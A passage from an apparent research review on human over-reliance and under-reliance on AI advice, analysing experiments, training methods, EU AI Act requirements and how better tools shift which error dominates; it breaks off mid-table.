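The main evidence that a short lesson can reduce both errors is a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*. According to Puppart and Aru's summary, university students read a five-minute text about AI and afterwards showed less over-reliance and less under-reliance. More caution alone could not have produced this result. Unless the result was due to chance, the students must have become better at judging the advice or at the task itself.

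The summary gives no error rates or sample size. It also refers to under-reliance on "incorrect" recommendations, but rejecting an incorrect recommendation is not an error, so it is unclear exactly what decreased. Puppart and Aru also suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated tools in earlier experiments.

For two of the other experiments, we can convert the error rates into d′ (discernment) and c (caution) to estimate which one changed.

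| | d′ without | d′ with | c without | c with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text about ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.37 | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| Disclaimer, law test | 0.26 | 0.70 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Disclaimer, jars | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Highlighting, law test | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| Highlighting, jars | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| Implied answer, law test | 0.26 | 0.53 | −0.28 | 0.07 |
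| Implied answer, jars | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.56 | 0.13 |

People became less willing to follow advice in all seven comparisons, though only slightly in two. Changes in discernment (d′) were mixed and less certain, with a standard error of about 0.3 each, roughly twice that for changes in willingness (c). The Estonian pupils gave no initial answers, so their figures come from all the puzzles and their d′ partly reflects skill at maths.

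The two disclaimer rows are the most informative. People saw the same warning in both tasks, but their discernment seems to have improved on the law test, while they only became more cautious with the jars. The wording of the warning can't explain that difference.

One possible explanation is that people could check the advice on the law test but not the advice about the jars. A law-test question contains everything needed to assess an argument about it. The photographs of the jars do not show how many beans are inside, because many are hidden. Someone who is told to verify an estimate but has no way to do it can only give it less weight. Bo and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the advice about the jars was longer and took more effort to work through.

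The hotel reviews fit this pattern too, since people were poor at spotting fakes and had little to check the AI's predictions against. The Estonian puzzles fit less well, because pupils could in principle have checked every solution, yet the group that read the full text showed no sign of better discernment. They may not have tried, since they spent no longer on their decisions than the other group. Or the puzzles may have been too hard for them, but the law-test participants also found their questions hard and still seemed to benefit from the disclaimer.

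Longer training might improve discernment more than a paragraph or a disclaimer does. Pupils who took Clerc and colleagues' two-hour school workshop, described in the previous section, accepted fewer suggested prompts overall (p = 0.022). Acceptance fell more for incomplete prompts than for good ones, but the difference between the two falls was not significant (p = 0.228).

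## Why do people reject right advice, and what changes that?

Even people who haven't been taught to be cautious reject right advice. In the Milan group's experiments, clinicians who had made a wrong diagnosis kept it about two-thirds of the time when the AI offered the right one. The causes differ from those of over-reliance, because people can accept wrong advice just by failing to check it, but to reject advice they need an alternative, usually their own answer. Under-reliance therefore depends on how people rate themselves as well as the tool.

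### Losing faith after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Depending on their group, participants first saw how the model had performed, how a person had performed (usually themselves), both or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or the person's would determine their bonus.

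The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and a person's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four experiments. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose the person.

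High expectations may be part of the reason. In the larger airline experiment, participants estimated how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right and how many they would get exactly right themselves.

| States ranked exactly right | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no predictions | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
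| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Experience made these estimates more realistic, and people still expected the model to do better than they would. But among participants who expected this, only 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the person also chose the person. People seemed to use the model only if they thought it was clearly better.

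These experiments don't give an under-reliance rate, because participants made one choice for all the predictions that counted. Someone who rejected the model might have used it for some predictions if they could have chosen separately for each one.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a field study, suggests that bad first experiences can also matter with chatbots. In autumn 2023, 216 university students had access to ChatGPT-4 during short science and economics quizzes. Thirty-four never used it. The others relied on it little overall, and those whose first attempts went badly often had the same trouble on later questions. Some of them may have written poor prompts, though, and students today know chatbots much better.

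### Evidence against a general aversion

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had more confidence in the model than in human predictions before they saw any results, so people do not simply dislike algorithms.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes mixed results in earlier research. People preferred their friends' recommendations to a recommender system's for books, films and jokes, but some experiments with logic problems favoured the computer. In Logg's own experiments, as summarised in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), an algorithm's judgement influenced people more than another person's did. Experts discounted the algorithm's advice more than laypeople did.

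Trainees may already expect the tool to be good, so a course that tries to persuade them to like algorithms may be unnecessary. They may instead need to learn what to conclude when the tool makes a mistake.

### Overrating one's own answer

One of the student-prediction experiments varied what participants had to do to earn a bonus. Some only had to get within 20 percentiles of the right answer, while others faced stricter rules. The easier target made people more confident in their own predictions but not in the model's, and they were less likely to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the targets at random, so this is good evidence that self-confidence can reduce reliance on the model.

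People may also give their own opinion extra weight because it is theirs. Participants seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this compares two separate experiments. But in both experiments, participants who saw the model err were less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own opinion can't explain all of the aversion.

A study by He and colleagues examined self-assessment more directly. In it, 249 online workers answered difficult multiple-choice logic questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, saw advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and answered again. After the first six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

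| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 35% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 42% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 73% | 45% |

People who overrated themselves rejected far more right advice. But the comparison is partly circular, because rejecting right advice lowers a person's score. Someone who guesses they got four questions right counts as accurate if they took right advice and scored four, but as overrating themselves if they rejected it and scored two. So some of the pattern would appear even if self-assessment had no effect on reliance.

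About half of the participants then received feedback on four practice questions. They saw the right answer and, if they had chosen a different one, an explanation of why it was wrong. Their estimates of their own scores became more accurate, but their reliance did not change significantly overall.

Under-reliance fell from 76% to 64% among people who had overrated themselves, but the drop did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underrated themselves, under-reliance rose from 32% to 55% and accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

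Chance is a simpler explanation. People who underrated themselves had often scored unusually well on the first six questions, and they would probably have done worse on the next six even without feedback. Both groups moved towards the study's average score of 57%. The researchers also compared everyone who had received feedback with everyone who had not, and found no significant effect on reliance or accuracy.

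The practice questions may also have taught participants that both they and the AI were less accurate than they had thought, which would give them no clear reason to follow the AI more. Its advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so participants saw its mistakes along with their own.

### Private information and control

People often reject advice because they have information the tool lacks. Some of these overrides are right, as the fourth section explained, but people err when they assume that a fact justifies an override just because the tool lacks it.

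Suppose a tool gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying, but a loan officer notices that the applicant is vague about their plans. Among applicants with this score, vagueness is twice as common in those who default as in those who repay. The odds of repayment therefore fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers the probability from 80% to 67%. The officer's observation is useful, but the applicant will still probably repay. Default would be more likely than repayment only if vagueness were more than four times as common among defaulters.

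Few people know such ratios for the things they notice at work. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) points out that an AI's explanations can't supply these ratios, because the AI can't take account of facts it never sees. People have to learn for themselves what their extra information indicates about the AI's accuracy and their own. The bail judges whose overrides were no better than random may never have had the chance to learn this.

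Some people also want a say in the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and were rewarded for accuracy. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight change can't correct a large error, so a wish for control seems to explain this better than a wish to fix the algorithm's mistakes.

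One way to make people less likely to reject good advice is to let them adjust an algorithm's forecast slightly. If they can move it by at most five points, they can add at most five points to its error, which may be much less than they would add by ignoring it. But this doesn't teach them when the algorithm is right, and it doesn't suit yes/no decisions, where slight adjustments aren't possible.

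### Explanations for people who distrust the tool

A tool can also adapt to changes in a person's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing fictitious patients. Each participant worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI, giving an initial answer before seeing its advice. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

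The doctors' results are recent evidence that trained professionals reject right advice. When their trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. The study had only 20 doctors, recruited online. The AI was also slightly less accurate than the doctors working alone (71% versus 74%), so they had some reason to prefer their own diagnoses.

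Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add a short explanation supporting its answer whenever a person's trust was below 5. In these low-trust cases, under-reliance fell by 13–31% and accuracy rose by 10–19%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Using both methods with the same people gave the best overall results.

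Always showing the supporting explanations was less effective and made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always saw explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by more than they increased over-reliance. Greater willingness to follow advice could produce this result without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a distrustful doctor follows 32% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice, a d′ of 0.94. If the doctor becomes more willing to follow advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong, d′ stays the same and those rates might rise to 50% and 17%. Under-reliance would then fall by 18 percentage points, while over-reliance would rise by nine.

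Slowing people down reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, though the delays came at different points. High-trust participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice, which gave them time to examine it. Low-trust participants waited ten seconds before the advice appeared, while a message said that the AI was thinking. The experiment therefore leaves open whether time to consider the advice helps distrustful people. Such time may have contributed to the success of the supporting explanations, because participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

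The method is also hard to use outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably work out people's trust from their behaviour, so a real tool would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. The method also changes the advice instead of training the person, who may go back to old habits with a tool that doesn't adapt.

### Teaching people where the tool is better

Another approach is to teach people which cases to leave to the tool. In a 2022 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI that was always right about some topics and always wrong about others. Online workers answered nine practice questions about short passages and saw whether they and the AI were right. They also compared similar and contrasting examples and wrote themselves a rule about the AI, such as "good at soccer but not other sports". In the test, they could answer each of 15 questions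 themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

The researchers scored answers by how closely their words matched the right answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they handed to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people learned when not to defer to the AI but not when to defer. The comparison somewhat favors the untrained group, who could see the AI's answer before handing over a question. Still, only 25 of the 50 trained people wrote accurate rules, and even they often failed to follow them. Those 25 scored 62.8 overall, and the rest scored 53.5.

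Since many people could not find the rules by themselves, the next version of the training supplied them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the process in five steps:

1. People do the task alone, and then with the AI but no training. The researchers record their answers and when they use the AI's.
2. For each case, the researchers work out whether the person or the AI did better.
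3. A program arranges the cases so that similar ones are close together. It then looks for regions where a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would work better than people's current habits.
4. A language model describes each region in words. The program looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.
5. Trainees try a case from each region with the AI's answer in view and learn who was right. They then see the description, the rule, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

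The program chooses regions by how many mistakes a rule would prevent:

- gain = mistakes with people's current habits − mistakes if they followed the rule

Suppose a region contains 50 foggy photographs. The AI is right about 45 of them, and people working alone are right about 30. People currently use the AI's answer for 20 of the photographs without knowing which of its answers are right, so they can expect 18 right answers from those 20 and 18 from the other 30. That makes 36 right and 14 wrong. If they always used the AI's answer, they would make five mistakes, nine fewer than now.

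Now suppose the AI gets 25 of 50 photographs of night-time highways right and people working alone would get 40 right, but people use the AI's answer for 40 of the photographs. They can expect 28 right answers. Ignoring the AI would give them 40, a gain of 12. The same procedure would produce a lesson against under-reliance from the foggy photographs and a lesson against over-reliance from the highway photographs.

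Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI was 78% accurate at this and people were 72% accurate. Training raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. In the second task, people answered multiple-choice questions on a range of academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, and training had no effect.

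MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that the researchers think the difference arose because the chatbot explained each answer, and those explanations already conveyed whether to trust it. According to the article, people who saw the rules during the task without any training became less accurate and slower. Mozannar suggests that they were confused, and that people "don't like being told what to do".

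The traffic-light result is encouraging because the training taught people where the AI was better as well as where it was worse. But accuracy can rise when either over-reliance or under-reliance falls. The whole gain could have come from people learning when to ignore the AI, which was also what participants learned best in the 2022 experiment.

### Experienced quiz players

Under-reliance can be rare when people want help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. For one type of question, a team agreed on an initial answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The initial answers were right 43% of the time and the final ones 82%. Choosing a correct AI answer whenever either system gave one would have scored only 78%.

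When a team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, the team missed the help 3.9% of the time. When a team was right and at least one AI was wrong, the wrong advice misled it 1.7% of the time. These percentages have different denominators, but rough counts show that both errors were rare, with about 20 cases of missed help and at most about ten of being misled out of 1,440 decisions.

In about half of the cases, the players had no initial answer or little confidence in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The clinicians in the Milan experiments, by contrast, had always committed to a diagnosis.

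Under-reliance was much higher when one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. In those cases, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, since agreement between a person and an AI is usually a sign that the answer is right. But an organisation that adds a second AI to catch mistakes should expect it to also confirm some of them.

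In another type of question, the AIs could answer without consulting the team, and the team could mute them for the rest of the match. Players generally seem to have been patient with the AI, since 73% of mutes came too late. Gor and colleagues instead suggest that teams gave up on an AI too soon after early mistakes, because they report that the average mute came 3.4 questions earlier than ideal. That figure is inconsistent with their others, because only 18% of mutes came too early, by 9.8 questions on average, so the average mute could have been at most 1.8 questions early.

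Teams also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Nobody had taught them how to choose, but they saw each AI's successes and failures as they played. Part of the improvement may be due to the questions, because the theme changed from round to round.

### What a lesson against under-reliance has to add

In the second section's example, the tool was wrong in 30 of 100 cases. A lesson on the tool's errors would cover those 30 but leave out the 25 cases in which the tool was right and the person's initial answer was wrong. All ten of the right recommendations that the person rejected were among those 25.

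Trainees need to compare the 25 cases where only the tool was right with the 18 where only the person was right, and look for what distinguishes them. The region-based training does something close to this. A list of the tool's successes would not be enough, because the person was also right in 45 of those 70 cases, and trainees can learn nothing from those 45 about when to switch.

Trainees also need to learn how to interpret a tool's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model outperform them and still rejected it, so a good track record may not be enough. A trainer could ask people to predict how many mistakes they and the tool will each make, then compare those predictions with the results. Someone who expects a tool to be wrong 15 times in 100 has less reason to abandon it after the first error. These experiments didn't include this exercise, so its effects on both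 under-reliance and over-reliance would need testing.

When trainees override the tool because of information it doesn't have, they could write down that information and later check how often overrides of that kind were right. The loan officer would learn whether vague applicants default often enough to justify rejecting them, but only if the bank approves some of them and tracks whether they repay.

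Everyone who uses a tool can study the same list of its errors, but lessons on when to accept its advice have to differ from person to person, because the tool outperforms each of them in different cases. A trainee radiologist may need to defer to an AI on scans that an experienced colleague reads better without it. To prepare these lessons, an organisation needs to know what its own staff would decide without the tool, which the Allegheny hotline doesn't record.

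## Why has training aimed mostly at over-reliance?

Training against over-reliance is more common than training against under-reliance, possibly in part because it is easier to prepare. The evidence for this and other possible reasons is indirect, because it comes from experiments, incident records and laws, not from trainers explaining their choices.

### Mistakes are easier to teach and to see

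Most of the lessons in the previous sections were about how tools fail. The Estonian pupils read about ChatGPT's weaknesses, the Berlin trainees experienced faults that an automated aid had missed, and people judging hotel reviews practised finding an AI's errors. Proposals for workplaces are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists suggested remedies for automation bias, including periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills" that check for over-reliance.

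Convenience is a more plausible cause of the imbalance than the content of these lessons, since a developer can list a tool's known errors without knowing anything about its users. The content can't fully explain the imbalance, because someone chose that content.

Over-reliance is also easier to notice than under-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and used three language models to identify those in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. These incidents grew in number as AI spread and made up a sustained share of all incidents over the past decade. A similar search for under-reliance would probably find little. If a doctor dismisses an AI's correct warning and misses a cancer, the hospital may record an ordinary missed diagnosis, and nobody would think to report it as an AI incident.

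Allegheny County offers a partial test of this explanation because rejections are easy to see there. An internal team reviewed the override rate every month, and some staff responded by accepting high-risk labels against their own judgement. This is only one workplace, but it suggests that managers try to correct whichever behaviour they can see in their records.

### Laboratory habits

Researchers need enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance, but too much of it makes participants distrust the tool. As a compromise, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. With only three wrong ones, a single decision changes a person's over-reliance rate by 33 percentage points, so it is understandable that other researchers make half the advice wrong.

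That choice makes over-reliance look more common than it would be with a better tool, and makes caution look less harmful. This may explain why trainers thought the evidence favoured teaching caution. It doesn't explain why some researchers measured only over-reliance, because they could still have measured under-reliance, and most experiments do measure both errors.

Another possible reason is that most participants are novices, who may over-rely more than experts do. Inexperienced radiologists did worse than experienced ones when an AI's suggestion was wrong, and laypeople lost more accuracy than doctors in the skin experiment. Among Gor and colleagues' quiz teams, one weak team over-relied on the AI and one strong team under-relied on it, but a team's skill at the quiz did not generally predict how well it used the AI.

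However, novices also have more chances to under-rely, as noted in the second section. Even before the debugging exercise, the people judging hotel reviews rejected correct advice at a higher rate than they accepted wrong advice. Novices' deference may have drawn researchers' attention to over-reliance, but it doesn't show that over-reliance is the larger problem, even for novices.

### Overrides that may be justified

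Trainers may also hesitate to correct under-reliance because some overrides that look like under-reliance are justified. For example, if a child protection tool predicts foster placements, training screeners to override it less could teach them to ignore dangers that rarely lead to a placement.

This is a good reason for restraint, but it applies to over-reliance too. In the fourth section's example, 45 acceptances counted as correct even though a child was later harmed. A trainer who doubts the answer key can't reliably identify either kind of error.

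Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, describe a similar difficulty in hiring. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI system selects three women and four men for interview. The system's provider considers a selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so a recruiter who accepts the list has over-relied on the system by the provider's definition. The recruiter's decision may still be lawful and reasonable, because EU discrimination law does not depend on that threshold.

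Doubts about the answer key can't explain the imbalance in laboratory studies either, because researchers usually know the right answers there.

### Is accepting wrong advice worse?

Trainers might reasonably concentrate on over-reliance if it does more harm than under-reliance. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) make this argument about community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. They write that in such work "being conservative is usually safe and being confidently wrong is not". An ASHA who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on the existing standard of care (her training, supervisors and colleagues), so the chatbot has at worst failed to help. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

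The researchers showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether they would follow the advice. On routine questions, they followed 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance was therefore the more common error and, on this argument, the more harmful one.

The main reply is that the existing standard of care may be the worse option. The paper describes ASHAs as having limited training, little supervision and delayed access to expert advice. One of them stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. If an ASHA ignores a chatbot's correct advice to refer a woman with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the woman may die.

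Over-reliance and under-reliance can also lead to the same action. In one of the study's scenarios, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The right advice is to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice is to stop. If an ASHA stops, the mother is in the same position whether the ASHA rejected the right advice or accepted the wrong advice. The difference may still matter when someone assigns blame or decides whether to introduce the chatbot.

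If existing care is the baseline, it should be the baseline for both errors. Accepting wrong advice makes things worse only if the person would otherwise have made a better decision. In the second section's example, the person accepted wrong advice 18 times but had already reached the same wrong answer in 12 of those cases.

How serious an error is also depends on what the tool advises. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that in high-risk settings a missed hazard is far more serious than a false warning. Either kind of reliance error can lead to a missed hazard:

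| Tool's advice | Person accepts wrong advice | Person rejects right advice |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a danger" | Unnecessary action | Missed hazard |
| "There is no danger" | Missed hazard | Unnecessary action |

Under-reliance may therefore be the worse error for a tool that mainly raises alarms. But an unnecessary investigation can distress a family, and an unnecessary operation can injure a patient. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper about people searching for information with chatbots, calls under-reliance understudied and potentially as harmful as over-reliance.

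The argument that over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance is strongest when a tool proposes a risky new action and the person has good alternatives. Even then, reducing over-reliance need not increase under-reliance. When the chatbot used the formal voice of the health department, the ASHAs followed about 90% of its right answers and only 8% of its wrong ones. When it quoted a fellow ASHA, they followed 86% of the right answers and 94% of the wrong ones. These figures come from only 64 answers in each voice, but a course that produced a similar change would reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

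### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives organisations a legal reason to worry about over-reliance. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in education, credit scoring, public services and criminal justice.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively and to disregard or reverse their output. Providers must also enable overseers to keep in mind that people may follow a system's output automatically or too readily, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. That text has no matching clause about rejecting correct output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but nobody has to confirm a decision to reject one.

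Other parts of Article 14 are more neutral. Overseers must be able to understand a system's "capacities and limitations" and interpret its output correctly, which could justify lessons on when to accept its advice.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. The European Commission included it in its first draft in April 2021, but the legislative history barely explains why. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest one possible reason, that occasional human error may be an acceptable consequence of leaving decisions to humans.

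Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may have an incentive to make overseers too sceptical, for example by attaching warnings that the output may be unreliable. If overseers then rejected correct advice, the harm would fall on the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about. They propose that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, so the standards would cover algorithm aversion and other biases.

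The Act's separate duty on AI literacy is more balanced. The original 2024 wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The amended text, in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* guide, requires only measures to "support the development of AI literacy" and states that organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level.

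The Act defines AI literacy as including awareness of both the opportunities and the risks of AI. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests teaching both, first in general and then for the system staff use. Its suggestions are not binding, and organisations can choose their own course content. A course that covers under-reliance could therefore meet the duty, but the duty does not specifically require one.

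The amendments are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that EU lawmakers adopted on 8 July 2026 and that took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also changed the timetable:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as education | 2 December 2027 |
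| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the December 2027 date replaces 2 August 2026, so the requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias does not apply yet.

The Act therefore can't have caused the earlier focus on over-reliance. That focus probably influenced the Act, since a European Parliament opinion on automation bias cited experiments in which people trusted AI more than their own judgement. But the Act could reinforce the focus as organisations prepare for 2027.

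Liability law may give businesses a more balanced incentive. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, considers over-reliance and under-reliance together when asking what businesses must do to prevent harm. Under German law, a business must take precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". If a tool's correct warnings could have prevented an injury, a court might ask why staff were free to ignore them.

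### What changes as tools improve

Suppose that when a tool contradicts a person's initial answer, the person follows 80% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. These rates are realistic. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed about 82% of right recommendations, and about 71% of wrong ones when the tool also showed predicted outcomes. Those figures include cases where people might have agreed with the tool anyway.

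For every 100 disagreements, the person makes this many errors:

| Times the tool is right | Over-reliance errors | Under-reliance errors | All errors | Errors if they always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 21 | 14 | 35 | 30 |
| 80 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 20 |
| 90 | 7 | 18 | 25 | 10 |

The person behaves the same way in every row. As the tool is right more often, the person has more chances to reject right advice and fewer to accept wrong advice, so under-reliance becomes the more common error once the tool is right in about 78 of the 100 disagreements.

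A course that was useful with an older tool can therefore become harmful. The course in the third section reduced the share of right advice that people followed from 80% to 65%, and the share of wrong advice from 70% to 50%. If the tool is right in 50 of 100 disagreements, the course prevents 10 over-reliance errors and adds 7.5 under-reliance errors. If the tool is right in 90, the course prevents two and adds 13.5. The course would then be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did more than 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

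The table counts how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the person, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of yes/no cases and its mistakes are unrelated to its users' mistakes. For three users who follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, 100 cases would look like this:

| User's accuracy alone | Disagreements | Tool right | Over-reliance errors | Under-reliance errors |
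|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 70% | 34 | 27 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

In this example, what users most need to learn shifts from when to accept advice to when to reject it as their own accuracy rises. Real experts may differ, since they often give advice less weight than novices do.

When a tool is more accurate than its user at yes/no decisions, it is right in more than half of their disagreements. Professionals are increasingly in this position. Berger and colleagues say AI now matches, and sometimes surpasses, human performance in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and detecting misinformation. Mayrhofer adds predicting loan defaults, but notes that AI still tends to struggle with unusual cases.

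In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, which include decisions by dermatologists and endoscopists, the AI was right in 77% of cases. Out of every 100 cases, it disagreed with people correctly in about 21 and incorrectly in about 13. If people follow 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, the rates given in the third section, they make about 14 under-reliance errors and three over-reliance errors. Most of these datasets date from 2019 to 2024, and a current AI would probably be right more often, which would give people even more right advice to reject.

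However, better tools won't always make under-reliance the main problem, because people may become complacent. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, and a complacent user follows 95% of its right advice and 90% of its wrong advice, the user makes nine over-reliance errors and 4.5 under-reliance errors. An organisation that upgrades its tool therefore needs to measure both rates again before it chooses what to teach.

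What training should focus on also depends on which cases people see. An organisation may let an AI handle the cases it is confident about and send only the doubtful ones to staff. Xu and colleagues tested an arrangement like this, and the AI was right on only 46 of the 122 questions that people received. Staff in that position would need to focus on recognising wrong advice, even if the AI were nearly always right on the cases they never saw.

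## How can people be trained when no answer key can be trusted?

Much of the training in the previous sections involved telling people whether each answer was right. This works for tasks such as spotting traffic lights, where the trainer knows the answer. In child protection, the trainer may have only a proxy outcome to mark answers against, and a diligent trainee will learn to match that proxy.

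The 1,000 low-scored cases in the fourth section show how misleading the marks could be. The proxy event followed in 25 cases, and the fuller record showed harm in 100, including those 25. Suppose a trainer marks practice on these cases using the proxy event as the right answer. One trainee accepts every low score, while another somehow recognises every child who will be harmed.

| | Accepts every low score | Investigates only the harmed children |
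|---|---|---|
| Answers the trainer marks right | 975 of 1,000 | 925 of 1,000 |
| Harmed children investigated | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The trainer would tell the second trainee that 75 of their 100 overrides were mistakes, and the trainee could most easily improve their marks by no longer overriding the tool. When the tool gives a high score, the same key would discourage trainees from accepting sound warnings, because many children in danger never enter foster care. Training could therefore increase both over-reliance and under-reliance while trainees' marks improved.

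In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) likewise object that performance measures using the tool's own target assume workers should "learn to act like the system would".

### Critical use

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, propose looking at how people use a prediction as well as whether their decision matches a label. They define "critical use" as the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge the person has and the model lacks.

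Suppose a hotline screener sees a low score after a caller has described a fresh burn on a toddler's arm. The score doesn't include anything said in the call, so the burn is a reason to doubt it. If the caller had mentioned only that the county had investigated the family before, that would not be a reason to doubt the score, because it already reflects past investigations. Critical use can also mean accepting a score. A screener who thinks a complaint about a dirty kitchen is trivial might see a high score of 19, read the family's records and change their mind.

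A trainer could look for both errors in this way without knowing what happened to the child. Accepting a score while ignoring an important fact from the call would suggest over-reliance. Overriding a score because of a fact the score already reflects, or one that has little to do with danger, would suggest under-reliance. Both are mistakes in reasoning, though, and the decision may still turn out to be right.

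Kawakami and colleagues tested training for critical use in a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. Novices practised making decisions with an AI's predictions, faster than real work allows and without putting any child at risk. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the case narratives, which were not among the model's inputs, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

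This is encouraging, because critical use requires drawing on information the tool lacks. But people who resemble experienced workers may still be inaccurate. Suppose a tool gives low scores to 100 children, 30 of whom are in danger, and experienced workers and novices each override it 30 times.

| | Experienced workers | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Correct overrides | 20 | 9 |
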